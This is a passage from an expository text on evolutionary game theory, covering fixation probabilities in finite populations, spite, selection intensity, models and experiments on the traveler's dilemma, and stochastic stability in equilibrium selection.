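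The same comparison works in any game played in pairs, with any number of strategies. If one strategy dominates another by a margin of ε but earns *K* less when the two meet, the dominated strategy has lower fitness at every mix once *N* exceeds 2 + *K*/ε. If the dominated strategy does not earn more when they meet, it has lower fitness at every population size.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an example of this last case. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other player's by *b*, defectors' average payoff exceeds cooperators' by *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1). The second term arises because nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator benefits the defectors but not itself. This makes cooperation less successful in a small population.

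### How much of the time the dominated strategy prevails

Higher fitness does not guarantee fixation, because the Moran process is random. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore added rare mutations and calculated how much time the population spends in each state in the long run. Let *μ*ₐᵦ be the probability that an A player's offspring plays B, and *μ*ᵦₐ the probability that a B player's offspring plays A. As both become very small, the share of time during which everyone plays A approaches

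$$\pi_A=\frac{\mu_{BA}\,\gamma}{\mu_{BA}\,\gamma+\mu_{AB}},\qquad \gamma=\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_A(i)}{f_B(i)}$$

where *i* is the number of A players. When mutations are this rare, a mutant's descendants almost always take over or die out before the next mutant appears, so everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. The number γ is a single A player's chance of taking over a B population, divided by a single B player's chance of taking over an A population. If both mutations are equally common, the population spends γ times as long playing A as playing B.

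In the game above, every factor of γ is greater than 1 when *N* is below 2 + 1/*d* and less than 1 when *N* is above it. With equal mutation rates, A therefore prevails more than half the time when *N* is below that value and less than half the time when *N* is above it. The table gives results for *d* = 0.1.

| Population size | Fitness of B minus fitness of A | Share of time everyone plays A |
|---|---|---|
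| 2 | −1 | 57% |
| 5 | −0.175 | 55% |
| 12 | 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.078 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.089 | 7% |
| 200 | 0.094 | 0.4% |

Even in the smallest populations, A has only a slight advantage in this game. If *d* were zero, γ would be exactly 4/3 for every population size, and a positive *d* can only reduce it, so A never prevails more than 4/7 of the time.

Spite is far more effective when it does more damage. Suppose everyone earns about 20 against B but only about 1 against A, and B still dominates A by 0.1. A then earns 0.9 against A and 20 against B, while B earns 1 and 20.1. A has the higher fitness whenever the population is smaller than 192. In a population of 12, the formula gives A a share of 95 percent, although everyone would earn more than 20 times as much if they all played B than if they all played A.

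When the margin of dominance differs between opponents, population size has a more complicated effect. In one of Taylor and colleagues' examples, the dominating strategy earns 3.1 against itself and 1.02 against the dominated strategy, while the dominated strategy earns 3 against the dominating strategy and 1 against itself. In populations of up to 21, the dominated strategy has the higher fitness at every mix of the two. From 22 to 101, each strategy does better when it is common, as in a coordination game. The dominating strategy always does better only in populations of 102 or more.

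### Schaffer's definition of stability

These results require a different test of stability. John Maynard Smith and George Price's original definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that resists rare mutants, assumes an infinite population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition to finite populations, in which a stable strategy is spiteful and becomes more so as the population gets smaller.

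Schaffer's method compares a single mutant with the other *N* − 1 individuals. The mutant meets only them, while each of them meets the mutant once. If *w*(*P*|*Q*) is what *P* earns against *Q*, a population playing *X* is in equilibrium when no mutant *Y* earns more than its rivals:

$$w(Y|X)\le\frac{(N-2)\,w(X|X)+w(X|Y)}{N-1}$$

In the game with A and B, below the limit of 2 + 1/*d*, the dominated strategy A satisfies this condition and the dominant strategy B does not.

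The effect is milder in the Hawk–Dove game, where two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, two Doves share it, and two Hawks fight at a total cost of *C*. If *C* is greater than *V*, the stable strategy in an infinite population is to play Hawk with probability *V*/*C*. In a finite population, Schaffer's condition multiplies this probability by *N*/(*N* − 2), if the result is at most 1. If *V* is half of *C*, the probability is 62.5 percent in a population of 10 and 51 percent in a population of 100.

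The correction does not always vanish this smoothly. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, gives an example with weak dominance. Strategy X earns 2 against itself and 0 against Y, while Y earns 2 against X and −1 against itself. X weakly dominates Y and resists invasion by Y in an infinite population. But in a finite population, a single Y player earns 2 from every opponent, while each X player averages slightly less than 2 because one of its opponents is the Y player. Y has the higher payoff until there are three Y players, however large the population is.

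Neill concludes that a few Y players would survive and could help another strategy invade later. But Neill doesn't account for chance. A lone Y player's lead is only 2/(*N* − 1), so its fitness exceeds the others' by about one part in *N*. With so few Y players and so small an advantage, a few unlucky deaths would often wipe them out.

### Taking over by chance

To study chance separately, suppose that a mutant strategy always has *r* times the fitness of the rest of the population. Each time the number of mutants changes, it rises with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and falls with probability 1/(1 + *r*). If there are *i* mutants, the expected value of *r*⁻ⁱ after the next change is the same as its present value:

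$$\frac{r}{1+r}\,r^{-(i+1)}+\frac{1}{1+r}\,r^{-(i-1)}=r^{-i}$$

With one mutant, this quantity starts at *r*⁻¹. It ends at *r*⁻ᴺ if the mutants take over and at 1 if they die out. The expected final value must equal the starting value, so the probability of fixation, ρ, satisfies *r*⁻¹ = ρ*r*⁻ᴺ + (1 − ρ). Solving this gives

$$\rho=\frac{1-r^{-1}}{1-r^{-N}}$$

If *r* is 1, the mutant is neutral and its chance of taking over the population is 1/*N*, because every current member is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later members.

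A mutant with a 1 percent disadvantage has *r* = 0.99. In a population of 100, its chance of taking over is about 0.0058, more than half of a neutral mutant's 0.01. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about 4 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a neutral mutant. If mutations in both directions are rare and equally common, the inferior strategy prevails 27 percent of the time in the population of 100 and 0.004 percent of the time in the population of 1,000.

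What matters is the population size multiplied by the disadvantage. If the disadvantage *s* is small, *r*⁻ᴺ is close to exp(*Ns*), and a mutant's chance relative to a neutral one is about

$$\frac{\rho}{1/N}\approx\frac{Ns}{\exp(Ns)-1}$$

A 1 percent disadvantage in a population of 100 therefore has almost the same effect as a 0.1 percent disadvantage in a population of 1,000. The last column of the table is for an inferior strategy that starts with half of the population.

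| *N* times the disadvantage | Single mutant's chance, relative to a neutral mutant | Chance of taking over from half of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 49% |
| 1 | 58% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.7% |

Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, looked for a boundary between where chance dominates and where selection does. They measured how long cooperators and defectors coexist, on average, in a population of size *N* if each starts with half of the population and defectors have a constant fitness advantage *s*. One unit of time is *N* births and deaths. When chance dominates, coexistence lasts about 0.69*N* units, so doubling the population doubles the time. When selection dominates, the cooperators decline exponentially, and doubling the population adds only about 0.69/*s* units. The change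 is fairly sharp and occurs when *Ns* is about 2.5, which is a population of 250 if the advantage is 1 percent.

Cremer and colleagues conclude that chance can partly resolve social dilemmas, because it lets cooperation last longer and sometimes win. But chance does not favour cooperation. At the boundary, cooperators who start with half of the population win only 22 percent of the time. With no disadvantage, they would win half of the time, and a lone cooperator among 99 defectors would win 1 percent of the time. Chance can also harm the strategy that elimination predicts, as when A fell below one individual in the earlier game with two rounds of elimination.

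In the game of spite with *d* = 0.1, B has the higher fitness in populations of more than 12. In a population of 100, B's lead of 0.089 is about 2.5 percent of a typical payoff of 3.5, so *N* times A's relative disadvantage is about 2.5. In populations between 12 and 100, B does better at every mix of the two strategies, but A often prevails by chance.

### Selection intensity

In most applications, the game is only one of many influences on reproduction or imitation. Models therefore often set fitness to 1 + *w* × payoff, where *w* is the selection intensity. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) explains that all strategies have almost the same fitness when selection is weak, and that the game matters more as *w* rises.

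In the replicator equation, using this fitness multiplies every growth rate by *w*. If *w* is ten times smaller, the population follows the same path but takes ten times as long. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) derives such an equation from a model of imitation under weak selection. In very large populations, the Moran process leads to a slightly different equation, which also divides growth rates by average fitness. This makes the speed vary along the path but doesn't change the path.

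In a finite population, *w* also affects the result, because it changes the size of the disadvantage relative to random fluctuations. Suppose a dominated strategy always earns −1 and the other strategy always earns 0. With *w* = 0.01, the dominated strategy has a 1 percent disadvantage, and in a population of 1,000 a single mutant playing it is about 2,300 times less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. With *w* = 0.001, its chance of taking over is 58 percent of a neutral mutant's. Weak selection is also one proposed explanation for high claims in the traveler's dilemma, the game in the next section.

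For spite, by contrast, a smaller *w* reduces the effect of both the *d* that A loses against each shared opponent and the 1 that A gains when it meets B. The limit therefore stays at 2 + 1/*d*, although A's advantage below it shrinks.

For very weak selection, a formula in Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, combines the two effects. Applied to the game of spite, it gives a single A player's chance of taking over as approximately

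$$\rho_A\approx\frac1N\left[1+\frac w2\bigl(1-d(N-2)\bigr)\right]$$

The 1/*N* outside the brackets is the neutral chance, and the expression in *d* is positive exactly when spite gives A the higher fitness. With *d* = 0.1, *w* = 0.1 and a population of 5, A's chance is 20.7 percent instead of the neutral 20 percent.

Such formulas are accurate only if *N* times the fitness difference is small. For a mutant whose fitness is always 1 + *s*, Sample and Allen approximate the fixation probability under weak selection as 1/*N* + *s*/2. With a 1 percent disadvantage, this is 0.005 in a population of 100, fairly close to the exact 0.0058. In a population of 1,000 it is −0.004, an impossible probability. Letting the population grow first and then weakening selection gives a different approximation, in which a disadvantaged mutant has no chance of fixation. The choice between them depends on whether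 selection is weak compared with 1/*N*.

### When a large population behaves like an infinite one

If the game and selection intensity are fixed, a large enough population behaves as elimination predicts. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that if one of two strategies is strictly dominant, the share of time the population spends playing it approaches 100 percent as the population grows. But for any given population size, the dominated strategy can still prevail often in games where its payoff disadvantage is small enough.

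*Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) considers what happens if selection weakens as the population grows. If fitness differences shrink more slowly than 1/*N*, *N* times the disadvantage still grows without limit, and the dominant strategy is almost certain to take over unless it starts out extremely rare, as a single mutant would be. If fitness differences shrink in proportion to 1/*N*, the balance between chance and selection stays the same as the population grows. If they shrink faster, evolution becomes nearly neutral. Even a model with a very large population can therefore be far from the replicator equation's prediction.

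Strictly dominated strategies are an easy case in this respect. In a game where two strategies can coexist, such as Hawk–Dove, the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture, but in the Moran process one strategy eventually takes over. Chalub and Souza showed that as the population grows, the winner is almost always the strategy that is more common in the mixture, from nearly any starting point. The result remains uncertain only when the mixture is exactly half and half. But as Cremer and colleagues point out, the mixture lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the population's size, so an observer of a large population would see the mixture that the replicator equation predicts.

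Ties can make a difference much sooner. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) studies a Hawk–Dove population with three inherited types. One always plays Hawk, one always plays Dove, and the third plays each half of the time, which is the stable strategy when *V* is half of *C*. Whenever half of all actions are Hawk, the three types earn the same. Earlier arguments held that chance disturbances in a large population would almost always lead to a population of only the third type. But if the three types start with equal shares, the paper's formula gives the third type only about a 51 percent chance of taking over, compared with 33 percent if all types were neutral. The chance stays at about 51 percent however large the population becomes, because the slight pull towards the third type and the random changes that oppose it both weaken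 in proportion to 1/*N*. Under strict dominance, by contrast, the payoff gap does not shrink as the population grows.

Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, found that no population size is large enough for stability to be reliably inferred from an infinite-population model in all games. Their test of stability is stricter than Schaffer's equilibrium condition. It requires a single mutant to have lower fitness than the others and a chance of taking over below 1/*N*. In an infinite population, only the first requirement matters, since a rare mutant with lower fitness never becomes common.

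For any population size, Molina and Earn can construct a game that meets the first requirement but not the second. People contribute to a shared benefit, and a mutant contributes slightly more or less than the others. A lone mutant has a small disadvantage, but two or more mutants have an advantage that outweighs it. Molina and Earn confirmed this in simulations of a population of 200 playing in groups of five. In a game played in pairs, a strictly dominated strategy cannot overcome its initial disadvantage this way once the population exceeds 2 + *K*/ε, because it then has lower fitness however common it becomes.

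## The traveler's dilemma

The two-strategy games in the last section needed one round of elimination. The traveler's dilemma can need nearly a hundred, and few people accept the result. Kaushik Basu introduced the game in 1994. In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline damages identical antiques belonging to two passengers. The manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each passenger to write down a whole-dollar amount from $2 to $100 without consulting the other. If the amounts match, each passenger receives that amount. If they differ, the manager treats the lower one as the true price. The passenger who wrote it receives $2 more than that price, and the other receives $2 less.

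In the general version, each player claims a whole number from *R* to *M*. The player with the lower claim receives that amount plus *R*, and the other player receives that amount minus *R*.

Two players who both claim 100 earn 100 each, but a player who claims 99 against 100 earns 101. Since 100 is never better than 99, we delete 100. That makes 99 the highest claim, and 98 is now at least as good as 99 against every remaining claim, so we delete 99 as well. After 98 rounds, only 2 is left, and both players earn 2.

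Animals may play a similar game. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* (Iyer, Reyes and Killingback, 2014) cites work on the greater ani, a bird whose females share nests. Each female ejects eggs from the nest until she starts laying her own. If both start early, both can lay many eggs. But a female who waits a little longer than the other can eject the other's eggs and do better, much like a traveler who undercuts the other.

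### How narrowly the top claim is dominated

A game with only three claims shows what kind of dominance is involved. With *R* = 2, the payoffs are as follows.

| | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **3 two thirds of the time, 2 one third** | 2/3 | 10/3 | 14/3 |

Claims of 2 and 3 each dominate 4 only weakly, because 3 ties with 4 when the opponent claims 2 (both earn 0), and 2 ties with 4 when the opponent claims 4 (both earn 4). No single claim strictly dominates 4, but the mixture in the last row does, beating it by 2/3 when the opponent claims 2 or 4 and by 7/3 when the opponent claims 3. Once 4 is eliminated, 2 strictly dominates 3.

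No other mixture has a larger minimum lead over 4, so the margin of dominance is 2/3. If 5 is added as the new top claim, its margin is 1/2. The margin keeps shrinking as the range grows, because a dominating mixture must include 2 to beat the top claim against an opponent who claims 2, and claiming 2 earns very little against high claims.

With claims from 2 to 100, the margin by which 100 is dominated is less than one ten-billionth of a dollar. This bound comes from a population in which most people make low claims and each claim is about 22 percent rarer than the one below it, apart from some irregularity near the top. The exact shares can be chosen so that every claim from 2 to 99 earns about 0.00000000003 dollars more than 100 does. A mixture's payoff is an average of its claims' payoffs, so no mixture can beat 100 by more than that in this population. Strict elimination therefore deletes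 100 in the first round because of a difference too small for any animal or person to respond to.

In most populations, 100 is worse by more than this. If *x*ₙ is the share of people who claim *n*, then *n* earns more than *n* + 1 by

$$R\,x_n+(R-1)\,x_{n+1}-(\text{share claiming more than } n+1)$$

Lowering a claim from *n* + 1 to *n* gains *R* against someone who claims *n*, because it turns a loss into a tie. It gains *R* − 1 against someone who claims *n* + 1, because it turns a tie into a win but lowers the claim by a dollar. Against anyone who claims more, it loses a dollar. Nobody can claim more than 100, so 99 always does at least as well as 100. Further down, a higher claim can do better than the one below it if enough people claim more than both.

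### The best claim in a mixed population

If every claim is equally common, the formula above is positive when *n* is greater than *M* − 2*R* and negative when *n* is smaller. The best claim is therefore *M* − 2*R*, or the one just above it, which earns the same. With *M* = 100, *M* − 2*R* is 96 for *R* = 2 but only 60 for *R* = 20. The table gives average payoffs against an even mix of all the permitted claims.

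| Claim | Payoff with *R* = 2 | Payoff with *R* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest permitted (2 or 20) | 4.0 | 39.8 |
| 60 | 42.4 | 49.9 |
| 96 | 49.1 | 42.1 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 40.2 |

With *R* = 2, claiming 100 earns only 0.06 less than the best claim, while the claim that elimination selects earns less than a tenth as much. Elimination selects the lowest claim for both values of *R*, but the size of *R* should matter to a player who expects a wide spread of claims.

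### What people claim

Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?* The researchers paired participants at random in each of ten rounds, and each participant claimed between 80 and 200 cents. Different groups played with different values of *R*. The table compares average claims in the last five rounds with the best claim against an even mix.

| *R* in cents | Average claim | Best claim against an even mix |
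|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 190 |
| 10 | 186 | 180 |
| 20 | 119 | 160 |
| 25 | 138 | 150 |
| 50 | 85 | 100 |
| 80 | 81 | 80 |

Elimination predicts 80 in every row, which is nearly right when *R* is 50 or 80 and badly wrong when *R* is 5 or 10. The averages for 20 and 25 are in the wrong order, probably because the groups were small and some happened to start higher than others.

People respond to *R* even when they have no chance to learn. Iyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 people played once, choosing claims from 180 to 300. When *R* was 180, nearly 80 percent claimed the minimum, and the average was 201. When *R* was 5, about the same proportion claimed the maximum, and the average was 280.

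Even people who understand the argument for the lowest claim may not follow it. In *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma*, Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018) include game theory experts among those who don't. For *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) had members of the Game Theory Society play the game with *R* = 2 and claims from 2 to 100. About a fifth of them claimed 100. Against the experts' claims, 97 would have earned the most and 2 the least.

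### Weak selection in a finite population

The replicator equation does not explain these results. Iyer and colleagues note that it leads to the lowest claim whatever the value of *R*. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics Resolve the Traveler's Dilemma*, Manapat, Rand and colleagues (2012) proposed that finite populations behave differently. In their model, players with higher payoffs are more likely to pass on their claims, and mutants pick a new claim at random. They derived conditions under which high claims are most common when selection intensity is very low.

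If mutations are rare, the population usually contains no more than two different claims at a time. Under weak selection in a large population, the claim that prevails more often is the one that earns more when the two are equally common. Let the claims be *n* and *n* + *s*. The higher one earns *n* + *s* against itself and *n* − *R* against the other, while the lower one earns *n* and *n* + *R*. Comparing the sums shows that the higher claim does better if

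$$s>2R$$

With *R* = 2, a claim of 100 thus loses to 99, 98 and 97, ties with 96, and beats every claim below 96. Adding up the comparisons between all pairs of claims shows that the highest claim is the most common if there are more than 4*R* possible claims, and the lowest is the most common if there are fewer. The game with claims from 2 to 100 has 99 possible claims, more than 4*R* = 8, so the most common claim is 100, the one that elimination deletes first. With *R* = 25 and claims from 25 to 100, there are 76 possible claims, fewer than 4*R* = 100, so the most common claim is 25.

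If mutations are very frequent, all the claims are present in nearly equal numbers, and *M* − 2*R* does best. For mutation rates in between, let *K* be the number of possible claims and *U* the average number of mutants per generation. Within the permitted range, the most common claim is near

$$M-2R+\frac{K-4R}{U}$$

In the game with claims from 2 to 100, evolution favours a claim of 100 as long as fewer than about 23 mutants appear in each generation. With 50 mutants per generation, the most common claim is 98.

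These conditions only rank the claims. When selection is very weak, every claim is almost equally common, unlike in an experiment where 80 percent of people choose the same number. Studying stronger selection requires simulation. Manapat and colleagues could match laboratory data by adjusting two parameters, selection intensity and the mutation rate.

The mutation rate in such a fit need not be tiny. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that mutation rates estimated from experiments with people are far above the range in which formulas for rare mutations are accurate. Iyer and colleagues doubt that very weak selection is realistic here, because it means that the game contributes almost nothing to a player's success.

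### Mutation that keeps high claims in play

In *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2023) found that high claims can persist even when selection is not weak, if the population stays varied enough. They start by comparing pairs of claims. If two claims differ by less than *R*, the lower one is the better reply to both, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. If they differ by more than *R*, each is the better reply to itself, as in a coordination game.

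For example, suppose everyone claims either 2 or 100, with *R* = 2. If a share *x* claims 100, that claim earns 100*x* on average, while a claim of 2 earns 2 + 2*x*. The higher claim earns more once *x* is above 1/49, or about 2 percent. *Evolutionary Stability in the Traveler's Dilemma* (2009) measures how stable an equilibrium is and finds that the lowest claim passes the usual test of evolutionary stability but is "not very stable".

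Any claims of 99 or 98 would undercut the 100s, so high claimers die out unless new ones keep appearing. Ramírez and colleagues introduced new ones by adding mutation to the replicator equation. Each offspring switches to another claim with probability *q*, and all the other claims are equally likely. With *q* = 0, claims disappear from the top down until only 2 remains. With *R* = 2 and *q* = 0.7, all the claims persist in similar numbers, and the most common is 96, the best reply to an even mix. With *R* = 30 and *q* = 0.2, almost everyone claims 2.

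In their simulations, the lowest claim was always the most common when *R* exceeded roughly 50√*q*. For *R* = 2, a mutation rate above about 0.16 percent would therefore be enough to change the outcome, compared with about 4 percent for *R* = 10. This fits the fact that claims at the top of the range are only narrowly dominated. When *R* is small, undercutting gains so little that a few high claims from mutation can make it unprofitable.

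Mutations must also be large for high claims to prevail. Ramírez and colleagues simulated a population of 100 with separate generations and limited how much a mutation could change a claim. Small changes led to low claims, because everyone else undercuts a mutant who claims slightly more. High claims prevailed only when mutants were common and could make claims far from those of the rest of the population. In this model, strong selection worked against high claims because it removed unusual mutants before they could benefit from each other.

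They also modelled two players who learn by reflection. Each player occasionally picks another claim at random, works out what it would have earned against the opponent's current claim, and adopts it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,\Delta)}$$

where Δ is the gain and β measures how strongly the player responds to it. With β = 1 and *R* = 2, claims fluctuate near the top of the range. With larger values of *R*, above about 9/β, they end up at 2.

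Ramírez and colleagues attribute the high claims in this model to payoff maximisation rather than mistakes, an explanation that is only partly convincing. Much of the upward movement comes from ties. A player who is being undercut earns the same from any claim above the opponent's, so their claim may drift upwards, and the opponent then gains by moving up too. But once both players claim 2, they can leave only if one adopts a claim that lowers their own payoff by *R*. With β = 1, a player who considers such a claim accepts it 12 percent of the time when *R* is 2 but only about once in 22,000 times when *R* is 10. In the limit where players respond perfectly to payoffs, they would never leave.

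### Trying each claim once

Berkemer, Starke and Kawamoto (2023), in *Sampling dynamics applied to the traveler's dilemma reveals non-Nash behavior*, assume that people know about payoffs only from experience. A person who reconsiders their choice tries every option once, each against a new random opponent, and then adopts whichever earned the most.

This rule makes the lowest claim very fragile when there are many options. If 99 percent of the population claims 2 and 1 percent claims 100, someone who reconsiders and tries the 98 claims above 2 has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁹⁸) of facing a person who claims 100 in at least one of those trials. Such a trial earns at least 5, while claims above 2 earn 0 against someone claiming 2, and the lowest claim usually earns 2. About 63 percent of those who reconsider therefore abandon the lowest claim, even though it still has the highest average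 payoff.

The rule also keeps dominated claims in use. A person may happen to try 100 against someone who claims 100, and 99 against someone who claims 40. The first trial earns 100 and the second 38, so 100 looks far better, even though 99 would have earned more than 100 against the first opponent and the same against the second. Because growth rates under this rule need not follow average payoffs, the theorems about monotone dynamics do not apply. Berkemer and colleagues proved that with enough options, almost every starting population approaches an equilibrium in which people make a range of claims.

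To explain the experiments, the model has to assume that players have a great deal of experience. Participants in Capra and colleagues' experiment could make 121 whole-number claims but played only ten rounds. The rule might better describe people who have tried high and low claims in many similar situations and remember which ones worked well.

### Noise and limited reasoning

Economists usually explain high claims without evolution. In *Stochastic Game Theory* (1999), Goeree and Holt used the logit rule, under which people choose better claims more often but sometimes choose worse ones. When *R* is small, a claim that is slightly too high costs little, so people often make such claims, which gives others a reason to claim more. When *R* is large, the same mistake costs more, so claims fall. Capra and colleagues fitted the equilibrium version of this idea to their data with a single noise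 parameter for all six values of *R*, one fewer parameter than Manapat and colleagues used.

Iyer and colleagues place the errors in the payoffs. If people sometimes misread a claim or write down the wrong one, a person who claims slightly less than the opponent will not always be treated as the lower claimant. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability of receiving the lower claimant's payoff when one's claim is *z* below the opponent's. A person who raises their claim slightly above everyone else's then changes their payoff at the rate

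$$\frac12-2R\,P'(0)$$

The first term is the gain from a higher price in the half of cases where the person counts as the lower claimant. The second is the expected loss from being more likely to pay the penalty instead of receiving the reward. If *P* is a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(−*kz*)), its slope at zero is *k*/4, so claims rise whenever *R* is less than 1/*k*. With 1/*k* = 10, for example, claims rise for *R* = 5 and fall for *R* = 20.

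This explanation of why *R* matters is simple, but because the rate does not depend on the current claim, the explanation implies that claims should move all the way to one end of the range. The one-shot experiment came close to that result. The averages of 119 and 138 in Capra and colleagues' middle treatments, if they represent settled behaviour, need a further explanation.

Another possibility is that people follow the chain of elimination for only a few steps. Someone who thinks that others choose at random will claim *M* − 2*R*, someone who expects others to reason that way will claim slightly less, and so on. With *M* = 100, this gives claims in the middle nineties for *R* = 2 and just below 60 for *R* = 20. These predictions depend heavily on where the reasoning starts. If people instead begin by expecting a claim of 100, a few steps lead to 99, 98 or 97 for any *R* above 1, which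 doesn't explain the effect of *R*.

The experts' claims fit this account only if the account is about what people expect others to do. Game theorists can carry out all 98 steps, but they may have correctly expected that other game theorists would not claim 2. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) reports an experiment that varied *R* and the minimum and maximum claims without giving participants feedback. The participants differed in how far they seemed to reason.

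### How much the fits prove

Weak selection can make a model look more successful than it is. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, criticise models in which mutants pick any offer at random, including the one by Gale and colleagues. Selection pushes offers towards zero, but offers picked at random average one half, so a researcher can obtain any average between the two by weakening selection. The results were quite different when Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants change their offers only slightly.

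The traveler's dilemma is a better test in one respect. Without selection, the average claim would be the middle of the range (140 in the ten-round experiment and 240 in the one-shot version). Actual averages were well above the middle for small *R* and well below it for large *R*, so random mutation alone cannot produce both. A model that matches every treatment with the same two parameters therefore explains much more than one that needs new parameters for each value of *R*.

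The other part of the criticism still applies, because high claims in Ramírez and colleagues' simulations also depended on mutants who could make claims far from everyone else's. People trying something new may prefer round numbers or small adjustments, so the rule for choosing mutants' claims needs separate evidence.

A more basic difficulty is that participants in the one-shot experiment had no chance to imitate or learn, yet their claims varied sharply with *R*. If evolution or learning explains those claims, it must have happened before the experiment, in other situations with similar incentives. The fitted parameters would then describe that earlier process, which no one observed.

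### What would separate the explanations

The distribution of claims distinguishes these accounts better than the average claim does, because frequent mutation and one step of reasoning both lead to an average of *M* − 2*R*. Akdeniz and van Veelen used the distribution of responders' minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game to reject both the evolutionary models and noisy equilibrium among selfish players as explanations of behavior in that game. All of those models predict that higher minimum acceptable offers are rarer, but laboratory data do not show this pattern. In the traveler's dilemma, limited reasoning predicts clusters of claims a few steps apart, while the logit rule predicts that claims with similar payoffs are about equally common.

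In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* (2008), Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied the two players' incentives separately by giving each player their own bonus and penalty, *R*. Changing a player's own *R* accounted for the whole effect of changing both. The opponent's *R* made a difference only when the player's own was low. This suggests that people react mainly to their own possible gains and losses and think less about how the opponent's incentives will affect the opponent's claim. When the two values of *R* differed, participants' expectations also did not match others' claims, which counts against any equilibrium in which beliefs are correct. Differences in risk aversion, which none of the evolutionary models above includes, explained much of how individuals changed their claims.

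Describing the same payoffs in different ways can test whether payoffs alone determine behaviour. Ispano and Schwardmann had people play the game once, anonymously, with the payoffs presented as either gains or losses. A model based only on final payoffs predicts the same claims in both cases. Different starting habits could explain a difference within the model, but the difference should then fade with experience, which only repeated play could show.

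Changing the lower limit on claims would be a useful further test. With *R* = 20 and a maximum of 200, one step of reasoning from an even mix leads to a claim of 160 whether the minimum is 80 or 140. Under weak selection with rare mutations, however, the most common claim should be the highest when the minimum is 80, because the 121 possible claims exceed 4*R*, and the lowest when the minimum is 140, because there are only 61. Frequent mutation would favour 160 in both cases, so researchers would first need to estimate the mutation rate, ideally from how often the same people try new strategies in a different game.

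## How a dominated strategy can decide between two equilibria

In the traveler's dilemma, elimination leaves a single prediction. In many other games it leaves several equilibria, so it doesn't determine which one a population will reach. A dominated strategy can affect which one that is, even if hardly anyone ends up using the strategy, so deleting it first can change the prediction.

In the following game, C earns *m* less than A against every opponent, where *m* is any positive number.

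| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **C** | 2 − *m* | −*m* | 20 − *m* |

A strictly dominates C, so we delete C. Elimination then stops, because A is the better reply to A and B is the better reply to B. This leaves two candidate equilibria, one in which everyone plays A ("all-A") and one in which everyone plays B ("all-B").

A's payoff of 20 against C still matters while some people play C. If *m* is 1 and a population following the replicator equation starts with 10 percent A, 75 percent B and 15 percent C, A initially earns 3.2 and B earns 2.25. A then takes over and C dies out. Without the C players, B would take over. This result depends on the starting shares, but C can also affect predictions that hold whatever the starting shares are.

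### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) showed that rare mistakes can select one equilibrium whatever the starting point. Suppose that in each round, everyone picks the best reply to the previous round's shares but occasionally picks another strategy by mistake. A population at either equilibrium would stay there forever if nobody made mistakes, but it leaves whenever enough people make mistakes in the same round.

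In the game without C, A is the best reply when more than 60 percent of the population plays it. Leaving all-B therefore takes mistakes by 60 percent of the population, while leaving all-A takes only 40 percent. The population spends more time at all-B because that state is harder to leave.

With C in the game, far fewer mistakes are needed to leave all-B. If a share *c* of the population plays C by mistake and the rest play B, A earns 20*c* and B earns 3(1 − *c*). A is the best reply once *c* exceeds 3/23, or about 13 percent, and everyone then switches to A. Leaving all-A still takes mistakes by 40 percent of the population, because mistakes toward C only make A more attractive, so rare mistakes now favour A.

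The number of mistakes matters because their probabilities multiply. If each person makes a mistake with probability ε, an event that needs seven mistakes at once is about ε² times as likely as one that needs five. As ε tends to zero, the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not tend to zero as ε does. Foster and Young introduced this idea in 1990.

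The next table is for a population of 11 in which each person makes a mistake 1 percent of the time and is then equally likely to pick any of the wrong strategies.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes needed to leave all-B | 7 | 2 |
| Average number of rounds before leaving all-B | 300 billion | 750 |
| Mistakes needed to leave all-A | 5 | 5 |
| Average number of rounds before leaving all-A | 23 million | 730 million |

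Without C, the population spends about 14,000 times as long at all-B as at all-A. With C, it spends nearly a million times as long at all-A as at all-B, although only about 0.5 percent of choices are C.

The number of mistakes needed does not depend on the margin *m*. Even if C earned 1,000 less than A, two mistakes would still be enough to move the population away from all-B.

With more than two equilibria, the population may pass through one on its way to another. Miękisz (2018) describes the standard method in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*. For each equilibrium, one finds the set of routes from all the others that requires the fewest mistakes in total. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable.

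### One mistake can be enough

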